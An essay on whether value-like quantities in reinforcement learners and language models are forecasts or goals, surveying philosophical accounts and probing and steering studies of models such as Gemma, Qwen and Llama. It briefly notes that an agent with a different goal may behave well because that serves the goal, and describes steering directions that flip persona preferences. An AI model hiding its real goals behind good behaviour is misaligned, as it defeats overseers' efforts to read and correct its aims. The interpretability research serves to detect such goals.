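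Values can meet the standard of reward without meeting the standard of accuracy. Suppose a Q-learning agent has correct values and someone adds 10 to all of them. The ranking of actions stays the same, so by the standard of reward nothing has gone wrong. But the learning rule still changes the values. With a discount of 0.9, each estimate has risen by 10 and its target by only 9, so the temporal-difference error averages −1 at every step before the last. The estimates fall until they are accurate again, although the correction earns the agent no extra reward. Rusanen and colleagues may be right about what the values are for, but the learning rule also makes accuracy a standard for those values.

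A prediction of reward does not always direct action either. Suppose an engineer runs a second program alongside a delivery robot. The program receives the robot's observations and rewards, learns the value of each move the robot could make, and displays the values on a screen. These are ordinary action values, with reward as their cumulant, but switching the program off would not change the robot's route. Likewise, removing the critic from a fully trained actor-critic agent would not change the agent's behavior, because the actor selects the actions.

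The opponent is right that something in a reward-seeking robot favours reward. A signal is the robot's reward because learning changes the robot's behaviour in ways that tend to bring more of that signal. This is a fact about how learning uses the reward, not about how the robot uses its values to choose. An actor-critic agent can therefore pursue reward even if its values no longer play any part in its choices.

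### When the question already contains a goal

A control demon's question mentions a goal. For example, how much light would the robot get if it went left and then always did whatever brought the most light? But a person can answer a question about a goal without having that goal, just as a chess commentator can work out White's best move without wanting White to win.

The comparison is not perfect, because a control demon uses its values whenever it calculates a target, by taking the highest of its own estimates. The actions it selects this way are only hypothetical, though, and need not match what the robot does.

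If a greedy target policy were enough to direct a robot, the Critterbot would also have had conflicting instructions from its eight sensor demons. That alone doesn't refute the objection, since people have conflicting desires too. But a person who loses one of two conflicting desires will usually act on the other, whereas the robot would still have spun at random if the researchers had deleted seven of the demons.

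### Whether a directive has to be a ranking

One could accept that form is not sufficient and still think it necessary. To maximise anything, an agent has to compare its options. Action values allow this because there is one for each action. The nexting robot's light prediction was a single number at each moment, so the robot could not have chosen an action by looking for the highest prediction.

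The point about maximising is good but needs two qualifications. First, a single value for each state can be enough if the agent also has a model of what its actions do. Rusanen and colleagues give such a rule, in which the agent predicts where each action will lead and chooses the action with the highest expected state value. Second, the numbers need not be expected sums, since only their order affects the choice.

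Other kinds of directing need no ranking. A braking rule can depend on whether a single number crosses a threshold, and a builder can follow a blueprint without comparing houses. Something can therefore direct action without having the form of a value. The form still matters because it determines which uses are available. For example, a designer who wants a robot to maximise something will need numbers that the robot can compare.

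### Values that have lost their use

The second conclusion is harder to defend when a system stops using its values. Suppose a delivery robot has learned its routes by Q-learning, and an engineer takes over with a joystick. The robot still calculates a value for each move, but nothing uses these values. If only present use matters, they stopped being directive when the engineer took over.

Millikan's theory gives a reason to resist this. On her theory, the content of a representation depends on its proper function, which is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. Things often fail to perform their functions. The eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye, though it may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out. A desire has the function of helping to bring about its own fulfilment, even if it is a desire to square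 the circle, which nobody can do. On this view, the robot's values could be directives even when idle, because they would still have the function of guiding its movements, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood.

A value's form doesn't give it this kind of function either. At the fork, a prediction demon with a suitable fixed target policy had the same values as the control demon. Suppose one set of values had been used to steer a robot for a year, while the other had only appeared in an engineer's report. If the first set were then disconnected from the robot, the two sets would still be identical but would have different functions. The objection therefore doesn't affect the first conclusion. But anyone who accepts it has to widen "use" in the second conclusion to include the past use that explains why the values exist.

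The joystick case also covers two situations. If the engineer will put the joystick down in an hour, the robot will go back to choosing by its values, so the values still help predict what it will do this week. If the engineer has deleted the action-selection rule, the values' history may explain why the robot has them, but it no longer helps predict the robot's movements.

### A history of learning

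Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system's history is essential to its having a goal. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action, on which a system acts only if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something about the system's surroundings. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, would meet this condition although it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

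During training, AlexNet receives the correct label after each photograph, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A Q-learning program that plays Atari games, however, receives only changes in the score as feedback, and its moves affect what it sees next. To play well, it has to learn moves that earn no points now but lead to situations where it can earn many.

Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if its outputs result from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to the later effects of those outputs. The process must also function to bring about more of a particular kind of feedback, such as reward. AlexNet's function is to classify images, and a heart's function is to pump blood, but neither has a goal.

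On this account, a game-playing program that has finished learning is still an agent, because its past learning explains its moves. A network that learned to copy those moves from a list of correct answers is not an agent, even if it plays just as well. The same would be true if the network copied the program's action values and took the action with the highest value. The two systems would have the same numbers and use them in the same way, but only the original would have a goal.

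It is hard to see what the copy lacks in practice. Butlin counts the original as an agent even after its learning has stopped for good, when it can no longer adapt if the game changes. The copy can't adapt either without a new list of answers, so the two differ only in how they came to behave as they do. Butlin similarly accepts that an exact replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

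The light-seeking demon is a difficult case for theories that rely on history. Its values came from a recording of aimless wandering, so when it first took control, no earlier success in reaching the light could explain why it had them. On Millikan's account, a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it. The demon's values could similarly take their function from the learning rule, which the researchers chose for finding good policies. But then the researchers' purpose is part of what gives the values their content, so two copies of the same learning program could produce values with different functions if they were chosen for different purposes.

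### Which uses direct

Almost any influence on behaviour is a use of some kind, so premise 4 is incomplete unless it specifies which uses make a state directive. If a robot uses a prediction as a landmark, the prediction affects where the robot goes, but it serves as a fact rather than as a directive.

In *Descriptive and Directive Representation*, a chapter of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) classifies a state by how it helps a system achieve its task functions. These are outcomes that the system produces reliably and that persist because of evolution, learning or their contribution to the system's survival. A state is directive if it contributes to these outcomes by bringing about some condition. It is descriptive if it contributes because the condition holds when the state occurs, and this explanation doesn't depend on the state causing the condition. A state can be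 both or neither.

For example, a motor command to raise an arm is directive because its job is to get the arm up. But muscles in the legs and trunk also respond to the command by tightening before the arm moves, so that the body stays balanced. In this second role the command is descriptive, because it serves as a sign that the arm will soon be up, and any other reliable sign would do as well.

Shea also gives an example in which a single cell changes roles. Place cells are neurons in a rat's brain that become active when the rat is in a particular location. Suppose that, after planning a route, the rat activates the cell for the next location as a target and moves to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity for its present location. The cell's content is "I am at this location" when the senses activate it and "move to this location" when it serves as a target.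 The content therefore depends on the cell's current role, which is very close to the second conclusion of the argument. However, Shea only supposes that rats do this, to illustrate the point.

Experiments provide evidence for a similar change. Rats that have repeatedly seen a light come on with food will learn to do things that switch on the light, even if it comes on without food while they are learning. Shea takes this as a strong sign that a representation of what is the case can become a representation of what to bring about.

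Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a higher standard. A state can shape what a system does without representing anything, as a heartbeat moves the blood. Ward calls such states triggers. To be a directive representation, a state must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, so the intention passes this test. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract fails it, because it can do so in only one way.

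Ward's reason is that calling a state a representation should help explain something. If a state always produces the same response, cause and effect are enough to explain what happens. But if it produces the same outcome by different means as conditions change, it is useful to say that it represents the outcome. The state only has to be capable of this, so a brain state that has always produced the same grasping movement still represents grasping if it would make the hand use other fingers after an injury.

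Some philosophers who study signals between a sender and a receiver hold nearly the opposite view. They think a signal is more directive the more tightly it is connected to one response, because a receiver that has to deliberate is treating the signal as information. Ward answers that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A tight connection isn't enough to make something a representation, because a heartbeat would then count as a command.

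Shea criticises Carolyn Price's earlier proposal, which also required varied behaviour, for leaving motor commands out of the explanation of how animals act. Ward accepts that many states neuroscientists call representations would no longer count as representations, and regards this as an advantage because scientists often use the word loosely. This disagreement is partly about what purpose the word "representation" should serve, but it also affects what one can conclude about a prediction that triggers a fixed response.

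### Three states under four accounts

Suppose a warehouse robot predicts how likely it is to hit something soon if it keeps driving forward. One version of the robot does not use this forecast. Another brakes whenever the forecast rises above 0.5. A third gains reward for deliveries and loses it for collisions. It has learned action values from this reward and always takes the action with the highest value. The table applies each philosopher's definitions to these cases, which none of the philosophers discusses.

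| Account | Unread forecast | Forecast that triggers braking | Action value that the robot maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Describes, if the learning rule counts as its user | Describes and directs | Describes, and arguably directs when it is the highest |
| Shea | Neither, unless it helps the robot perform some task | Describes and directs | Describes, while the command to the wheels directs |
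| Butlin | Gives the robot no goal | Gives the robot no goal | Belongs to a robot with a goal |
| Ward | Not a directive state | A trigger, if there is only one way to brake | A weak candidate for a directive representation |

None of these accounts makes the unread forecast directive, so all four support the first conclusion. Millikan's may face a difficulty, though, because Marc Artiga has argued that her definitions make every representation directive. He reasons that a description has content only if its users should respond to it in some way, so it always directs them to do one of a possibly very long list of things. If Artiga were right, premise 2 would be false on Millikan's account for any forecast that had a user. Shea replies that "do one of these many things" explains too little about a system's success to count as content, and he thinks Millikan could give a similar answer.

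The accounts differ most on the braking forecast. It resembles the hen's call in having both descriptive content ("collision ahead") and directive content ("brake"). Shea similarly judges that an estimate of motion in the visual system would direct as well as describe if it led straight to a reaching movement, but that in people the response probably depends too much on context for the estimate to direct.

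On Ward's account, the forecast could represent stopping if the robot could stop by reversing its wheels or turning up a ramp as well as by braking, and the forecast made it use whichever method would work. But it isn't clear how to count methods. Braking at 80% of full pressure and at 90% might be two behaviours or one, and Ward discusses the same problem for a heart that beats at 80 or 90 beats per minute. Which differences count might depend on the purpose of the explanation or on the part of the system that uses the representation. Ward sketches both answers and acknowledges that each has problems.

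The braking robot would arguably pass Dretske's test, since it has learned when to brake from signs of a coming collision. But it has no goal on Butlin's account, because it doesn't learn what braking achieves. If the floor were so slippery that braking caused more collisions, the robot would keep braking, while the robot that maximises action values would learn to do something else.

That third robot has a goal on Butlin's account, but the goal belongs to the whole robot and not to any one of its values. Butlin later argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems which use a model to search through the consequences of their actions can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A robot that only looks up stored values lacks this further ability.

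The action values themselves are less clearly directive. Millikan counts an animal's perception of a possible action as directive, because there is no reason to represent what one can do unless one sometimes does it. This fits the highest value well, but a low value is useful because it keeps the robot from taking the action. Shea treats only the outputs as directive in a system that calculates how likely each of its possible actions is to earn a reward. By the same reasoning, the warehouse robot's values remain descriptions even while it maximises them, and the first directive state is the command to its wheels.

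Ward also requires a directive representation to make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in what happens. A single action value meets this requirement poorly. If going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.6, reducing the first value to 0.7 doesn't change the choice, but reducing it to 0.5 reverses it. The weights in the food-and-water example are a better candidate. A high weight on food could lead the animal to food by different actions in different places, and gradually shifting weight to water would gradually change which opportunities it took.

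Premise 4 is compatible with these verdicts, since the third robot's values influence its actions only because it uses them to choose. The second conclusion is too strong, because a system can use a value to direct its behaviour while the value itself remains descriptive. On Shea's account, this seems to happen when an agent maximises.

The number itself would be directive if a robot used it as a level of return to reach. Shea describes systems that work this way, comparing a target with the present state and acting until the two match. At the fork, a robot that maximises light goes left, but a robot with a target of 0.6 would go right. For that robot, 0.6 would be like an item on a shopping list, and a reading of 1 would be a failure.

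## What a value-like quantity inside a trained network shows about its goals

When engineers write an action-selection rule, they know which numbers it compares. A trained neural network comes with no such description, so a researcher has to infer its goals from its behaviour and internal activity. Behaviour alone can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may pursue a goal and fail only for lack of ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal.

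Suppose a researcher looks inside a robot's network and finds activity that rises and falls with the light the robot can expect to receive. There are three possible readings:

- The activity is a by-product. Nothing that affects the robot's actions reads it. Training on an auxiliary task can leave predictions like this behind.
- The activity is a forecast that the network uses as a fact, for example to judge whether the camera will work.
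- The activity is a score. The network compares it across actions and favours the action with the highest one.

Only the third reading suggests that the robot is trying to reach light. On the second, it might be seeking light, avoiding it or doing something unrelated.

### What a probe can detect

A probe is a simple model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activity. For the most common kind, a researcher records the activity h, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, in many situations and works out the value v in each. The researcher then chooses weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is as close as possible to v. If the probe also predicts v accurately in new situations, the value is called "decodable".

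This calculation uses only the activity and the value, not anything that happens later in the network. Suppose two robots have identical networks, except that an engineer has cut the connections between the probed layer and the wheels in one of them. Given the same situations, the probe will have the same weights and accuracy in both.

A probe can also compute something the network doesn't. If five features each track the brightness of a different lamp, a probe can add them up to predict the total light, even if no part of the network ever adds them.

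Changing an agent's surroundings gives better evidence of what its value estimate represents. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a way to do this in Crafter, a survival game in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The method freezes the agent's network, adds a diamond to the scene and measures how the value estimate changes. If the estimate rises whether or not the player has the pickaxe, it reflects only an association between diamonds and reward, but if it rises only when the player has the pickaxe, it reflects something about how the game works. Passing this test doesn't show that the estimate is used to choose actions, because a critic could pass it in an actor-critic agent whose actor chooses every move.

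### Changing the quantity

A more direct approach is to change the activity and see what the agent does. Researchers often do this by "steering", or adding a fixed pattern to the activity while the network runs. If behaviour changes systematically, the value-like quantity is much less likely to be a by-product.

This doesn't rule out the other two readings, because changing a belief also changes action. Someone who becomes more confident that it will rain is more likely to take an umbrella, but that doesn't mean they want rain.

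Two hypothetical robots reach a fork, and both forecast a light reading of 0.5 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The light-seeker uses these forecasts as its scores, while the light-avoider multiplies them by −1 to get its scores. Each robot goes left with probability σ(5 × (left score − right score)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of the pigeons. The table gives each robot's probability of going left.

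| Intervention | Light-seeker | Light-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% |
| Raise the forecast for the left by 0.4 | 82% | 18% |
| Raise the final score for the left by 0.4 | 82% | 92% |

Raising the forecast makes the seeker more likely to go left and the avoider less likely to, while raising the score makes both robots more likely to go left. The two interventions have the same effect on the seeker, so a researcher with only that robot could not tell a forecast from a score.

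A researcher can test how a value-like quantity works by raising it for one option in two versions of a system that have opposite preferences about some outcome. The quantity works as a forecast if their choices move in opposite directions, and as a score if both move towards the option.

The test has several weaknesses:

- A motor command would pass as a score, since strengthening the command to turn left makes both robots turn left. To count as a score, the quantity should also change when the system's preferences change.
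- If neither robot's behaviour changes, the quantity may be a by-product, but the network may also have a second copy of it, or the intervention may have missed the part that matters.
- An intervention can push activity outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives synthetic examples in which this activates pathways that are normally hidden, and the behaviour still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.
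- Some systems have no separate score. A robot can avoid light by taking the action with the lowest forecast, while another seeks light by taking the highest. The test would classify the number as a forecast in both, although both use it directly to choose. That seems the right answer, because the preference lies in the rule.

### Error signals with and without reward

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for reinforcement-learning quantities in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then searched for features that matched the temporal-difference errors of a Q-learning program.

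In one task, the model had to choose left or right twice to earn a reward, and could improve over 30 rounds by reading the record of earlier rounds. A feature partway through the network had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers set this feature to 0 before each choice, the model earned significantly less and its choices looked less like Q-learning.

The model therefore seems to use this feature, but an error signal is not a score. Removing the signal could make the model's estimates of what each choice leads to less accurate, and poor estimates would lead to poor choices whether the value-like quantity is a forecast or a score.

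A second task fits the forecast reading better. The model read a record of a Q-learning program moving around a grid and had to predict the program's next move. Again, some features tracked the program's action values, and switching off four error features made the model's predictions significantly worse. These values were for the program's goal, and the model was predicting the program's moves rather than choosing its own.

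The third task had no rewards. The model read a random walk around 15 connected points and predicted the next point. Each point led to about four others, so the best possible accuracy was close to 25%. One feature had a correlation of up to 0.60 with the errors that would train a successor representation, and setting that feature to 0 reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A temporal-difference error inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is pursuing reward. This is consistent with GVFs, which use the same error to learn about any signal.

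### Deleting the neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. They found that the probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they call these value neurons.

One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 trained with reinforcement learning. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to 0 reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Setting the same number of random neurons to 0 left accuracy at 74.6%. In one of the four layers, zeroing the value neurons cut mathematics accuracy by 38 points but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

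The rest of the network very likely uses these neurons. It is less clear what they contribute, because a neuron can carry several quantities at once and deleting it removes them all. The network may therefore need these neurons for something other than the value signal. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and mention that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity. In one of the layers, deleting neurons chosen by a standard method for finding important neurons, which takes no account of reward, reduced accuracy to 48.2%.

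The probe may also be measuring how hard a question is. In four other models, tested on two sets of questions, the value neurons were read before the model began its answer. On average, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong about 67% of the time. Question length alone gave the correct ranking 62% of the time.

Even if the neurons carry an estimate of success, deleting them doesn't show how the model uses it. The model might use the estimate as a forecast, to decide whether to check its work, or as a score, to choose its next step.

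Xu and colleagues also built a system that uses a similar quantity as a score. They trained another probe to detect whether each new paragraph of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. A search program then had the model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest reading. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose among the versions at random. But the search program made the choices, so the result doesn't show that the models compare these readings themselves. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a value estimate read from a model's internal states to help train the model by reinforcement learning.

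### Agents that choose the worse action

If a network chose actions only by a value that a probe can decode, it would nearly always choose the action the probe ranks highest. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that three language models often chose a different action.

In the first of two tasks, the model moved around a five-by-five grid towards a goal. It could see only the four neighbouring cells but kept a record of cells it had seen earlier. The researchers defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining path on the known part of the map. In the second task, WebShop, the model searched a simulated online shop for a product that matched an instruction. The value of clicking on a product was the average reward over 40 attempts to continue from there.

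Probes ranked the options well in both tasks. In the grid, they usually succeeded even when the model had to take a detour, so they were measuring more than the distance to the goal. The table gives the share of decisions in which the probe identified the better action but the model chose a worse one. It also gives the results of steering the models towards the action the probe ranked highest.

| Model | Grid: probe right, choice wrong | Grid: success rate, before and after steering | WebShop: probe right, choice wrong | WebShop: average reward, before and after steering |
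|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% → 30% | 43.9% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% → 64% | 39.8% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% → 68% | 39.8% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

In the grid, the reverse case, where the model chose correctly and the probe was wrong, made up less than 2% of decisions. A researcher who treated the probe's ranking as the model's preference would often have predicted the wrong move. This doesn't make the value a by-product, because the models frequently moved back and forth between the same places, and a strong tendency to repeat earlier moves could override a score that the models do use.

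Luo and colleagues first tried to steer the models by adding the probe's direction to their activity. They used a strength that should have produced the intended change in value, but the models' choices barely changed. A method they call Natural Value Transport worked better. It compares pairs of cases with different values and learns how the activity as a whole differs between them.

Steering along the probe's direction and adding the learned difference can affect the network's choice differently. Suppose two parts of the activity rise with value. One is an exact copy of the value that the rest of the network doesn't use, and the other is a noisy copy that affects the choice. The probe puts nearly all its weight on the exact copy because that copy predicts value better, so steering along the probe's direction mainly changes the unused part. The learned difference includes both parts, so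 adding it does affect the choice.

With the new method, steering in the later layers shifted choices fairly consistently, while random changes of the same size did not. The gains in the table come from this method. In the grid, the researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the probe's highest-ranked valid move, so steering may not account for all of the improvement there.

These results count against the by-product reading for the activity that the second method changes, but they don't decide between the other two. In the grid, the method learned from pairs of scenes in which a cell was either blocked or free. Adding the difference in activity might raise the score of a move, or it might make the network treat the cell as free, which would also attract an agent trying to reach the goal. The light-seeker test could distinguish these possibilities with an agent instructed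 to stay as far from the goal as possible. That agent should become less likely to take the shorter path if the change makes the network treat the cell as free, but more likely to take it if the change raises the move's score.

### The same direction in personas with opposite tastes

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran an experiment much closer to the light-seeker test. They repeatedly let Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do. From its choices among thousands of tasks, they calculated a utility for each one, higher for tasks it chose more often. These utilities rank options as action values do, but they are not expected sums of a signal.

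A probe predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. The probability that the model chose a task rose from about 0.01 with strong steering against it to about 0.99 with strong steering towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

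That alone would not make the direction a score, because many directions affect what a model writes. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified such directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction in Gemma might represent a property that the model likes, such as harmlessness, and steering would then make a task seem more harmless.

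The researchers tested whether the direction stood for harmlessness by prompting the model to play personas with different tastes. The default assistant preferred benign tasks to harmful ones, and the utilities of an "evil" persona had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). Steering towards a task with the direction, which was learned only from the assistant's choices, made all six personas more likely to choose that task. The average probability went from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the evil persona could be made to choose helpful tasks. If the direction stood for harmlessness, steering towards a task should have made the evil persona less likely to choose it.

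A motor command could have produced this result too, but the direction also responds to changes in preference. When the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's readings for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them. At the end of an answer, the probe's readings were higher for benign answers than for harmful ones with the assistant, and the reverse with the evil persona. At the end of the request, the gap narrowed with the evil persona but did not reverse.

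Together, these results are good evidence that the direction works as a score in Gemma. The direction might instead make a task more prominent in the prompt, which could attract any persona. Gilg and colleagues argue that it does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, but they accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on prominence.

The steering result also did not carry over to a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe was even more accurate there, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers suggest that the model's different architecture may require a different kind of intervention. Until someone finds one, the Qwen result is compatible with all three readings.

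Even in Gemma, a researcher who has found the score also needs to know what makes it high for the persona in use to predict what the model will favour. The same direction helps the model choose helpful tasks under one persona and harmful tasks under another, much as the same value formula can apply to an animal that wants food or one that wants water.

### When one pattern does both jobs

The light-seeker test assumes that an intervention changes either a forecast or a score, not both. Suppose strengthening one pattern of activity raises the forecast for the left by 0.4 and also directly adds 0.4 to the left's final score. The seeker's probability of going left rises from 38% to 97%. In the avoider, the higher forecast lowers the score by 0.4 and the direct effect raises it by 0.4, so the probability stays at 62%. Someone who tested only the avoider would conclude that the network doesn't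 use the pattern.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report a pattern that may be of this kind. They recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, and found the direction along which the activity varied most. The activity's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

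The same direction also distinguished true statements from false ones. When the model judged simple facts about the order of the alphabet, readings along the direction that separated true from false had a correlation of 0.995 with readings along the direction from the value statements. Steering along the value direction changed which word the model preferred when one was positive and the other negative, but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

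Steering also changed the model's answers to factual questions, and its reasoning changed to match. In one case, the output justified the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically on the grounds that "i" comes before "h".

A change in this direction could therefore alter what the model treats as true, what it treats as good, or both. Like the hen's call, the pattern may both describe and direct. It may also represent something simpler, such as a readiness to agree, which would affect answers about both facts and values. Steering a single version of the model can't distinguish these possibilities.

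Testing a model under opposite preferences may help show whether a direction inside it tracks preference or truth. The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma gave higher readings for true statements than for false ones. When a prompt told the model to play a compulsive liar, the false statements got the higher readings. If the direction only tracked which statements the model represented as true, the readings should not have reversed, unless the prompt also changed that representation.
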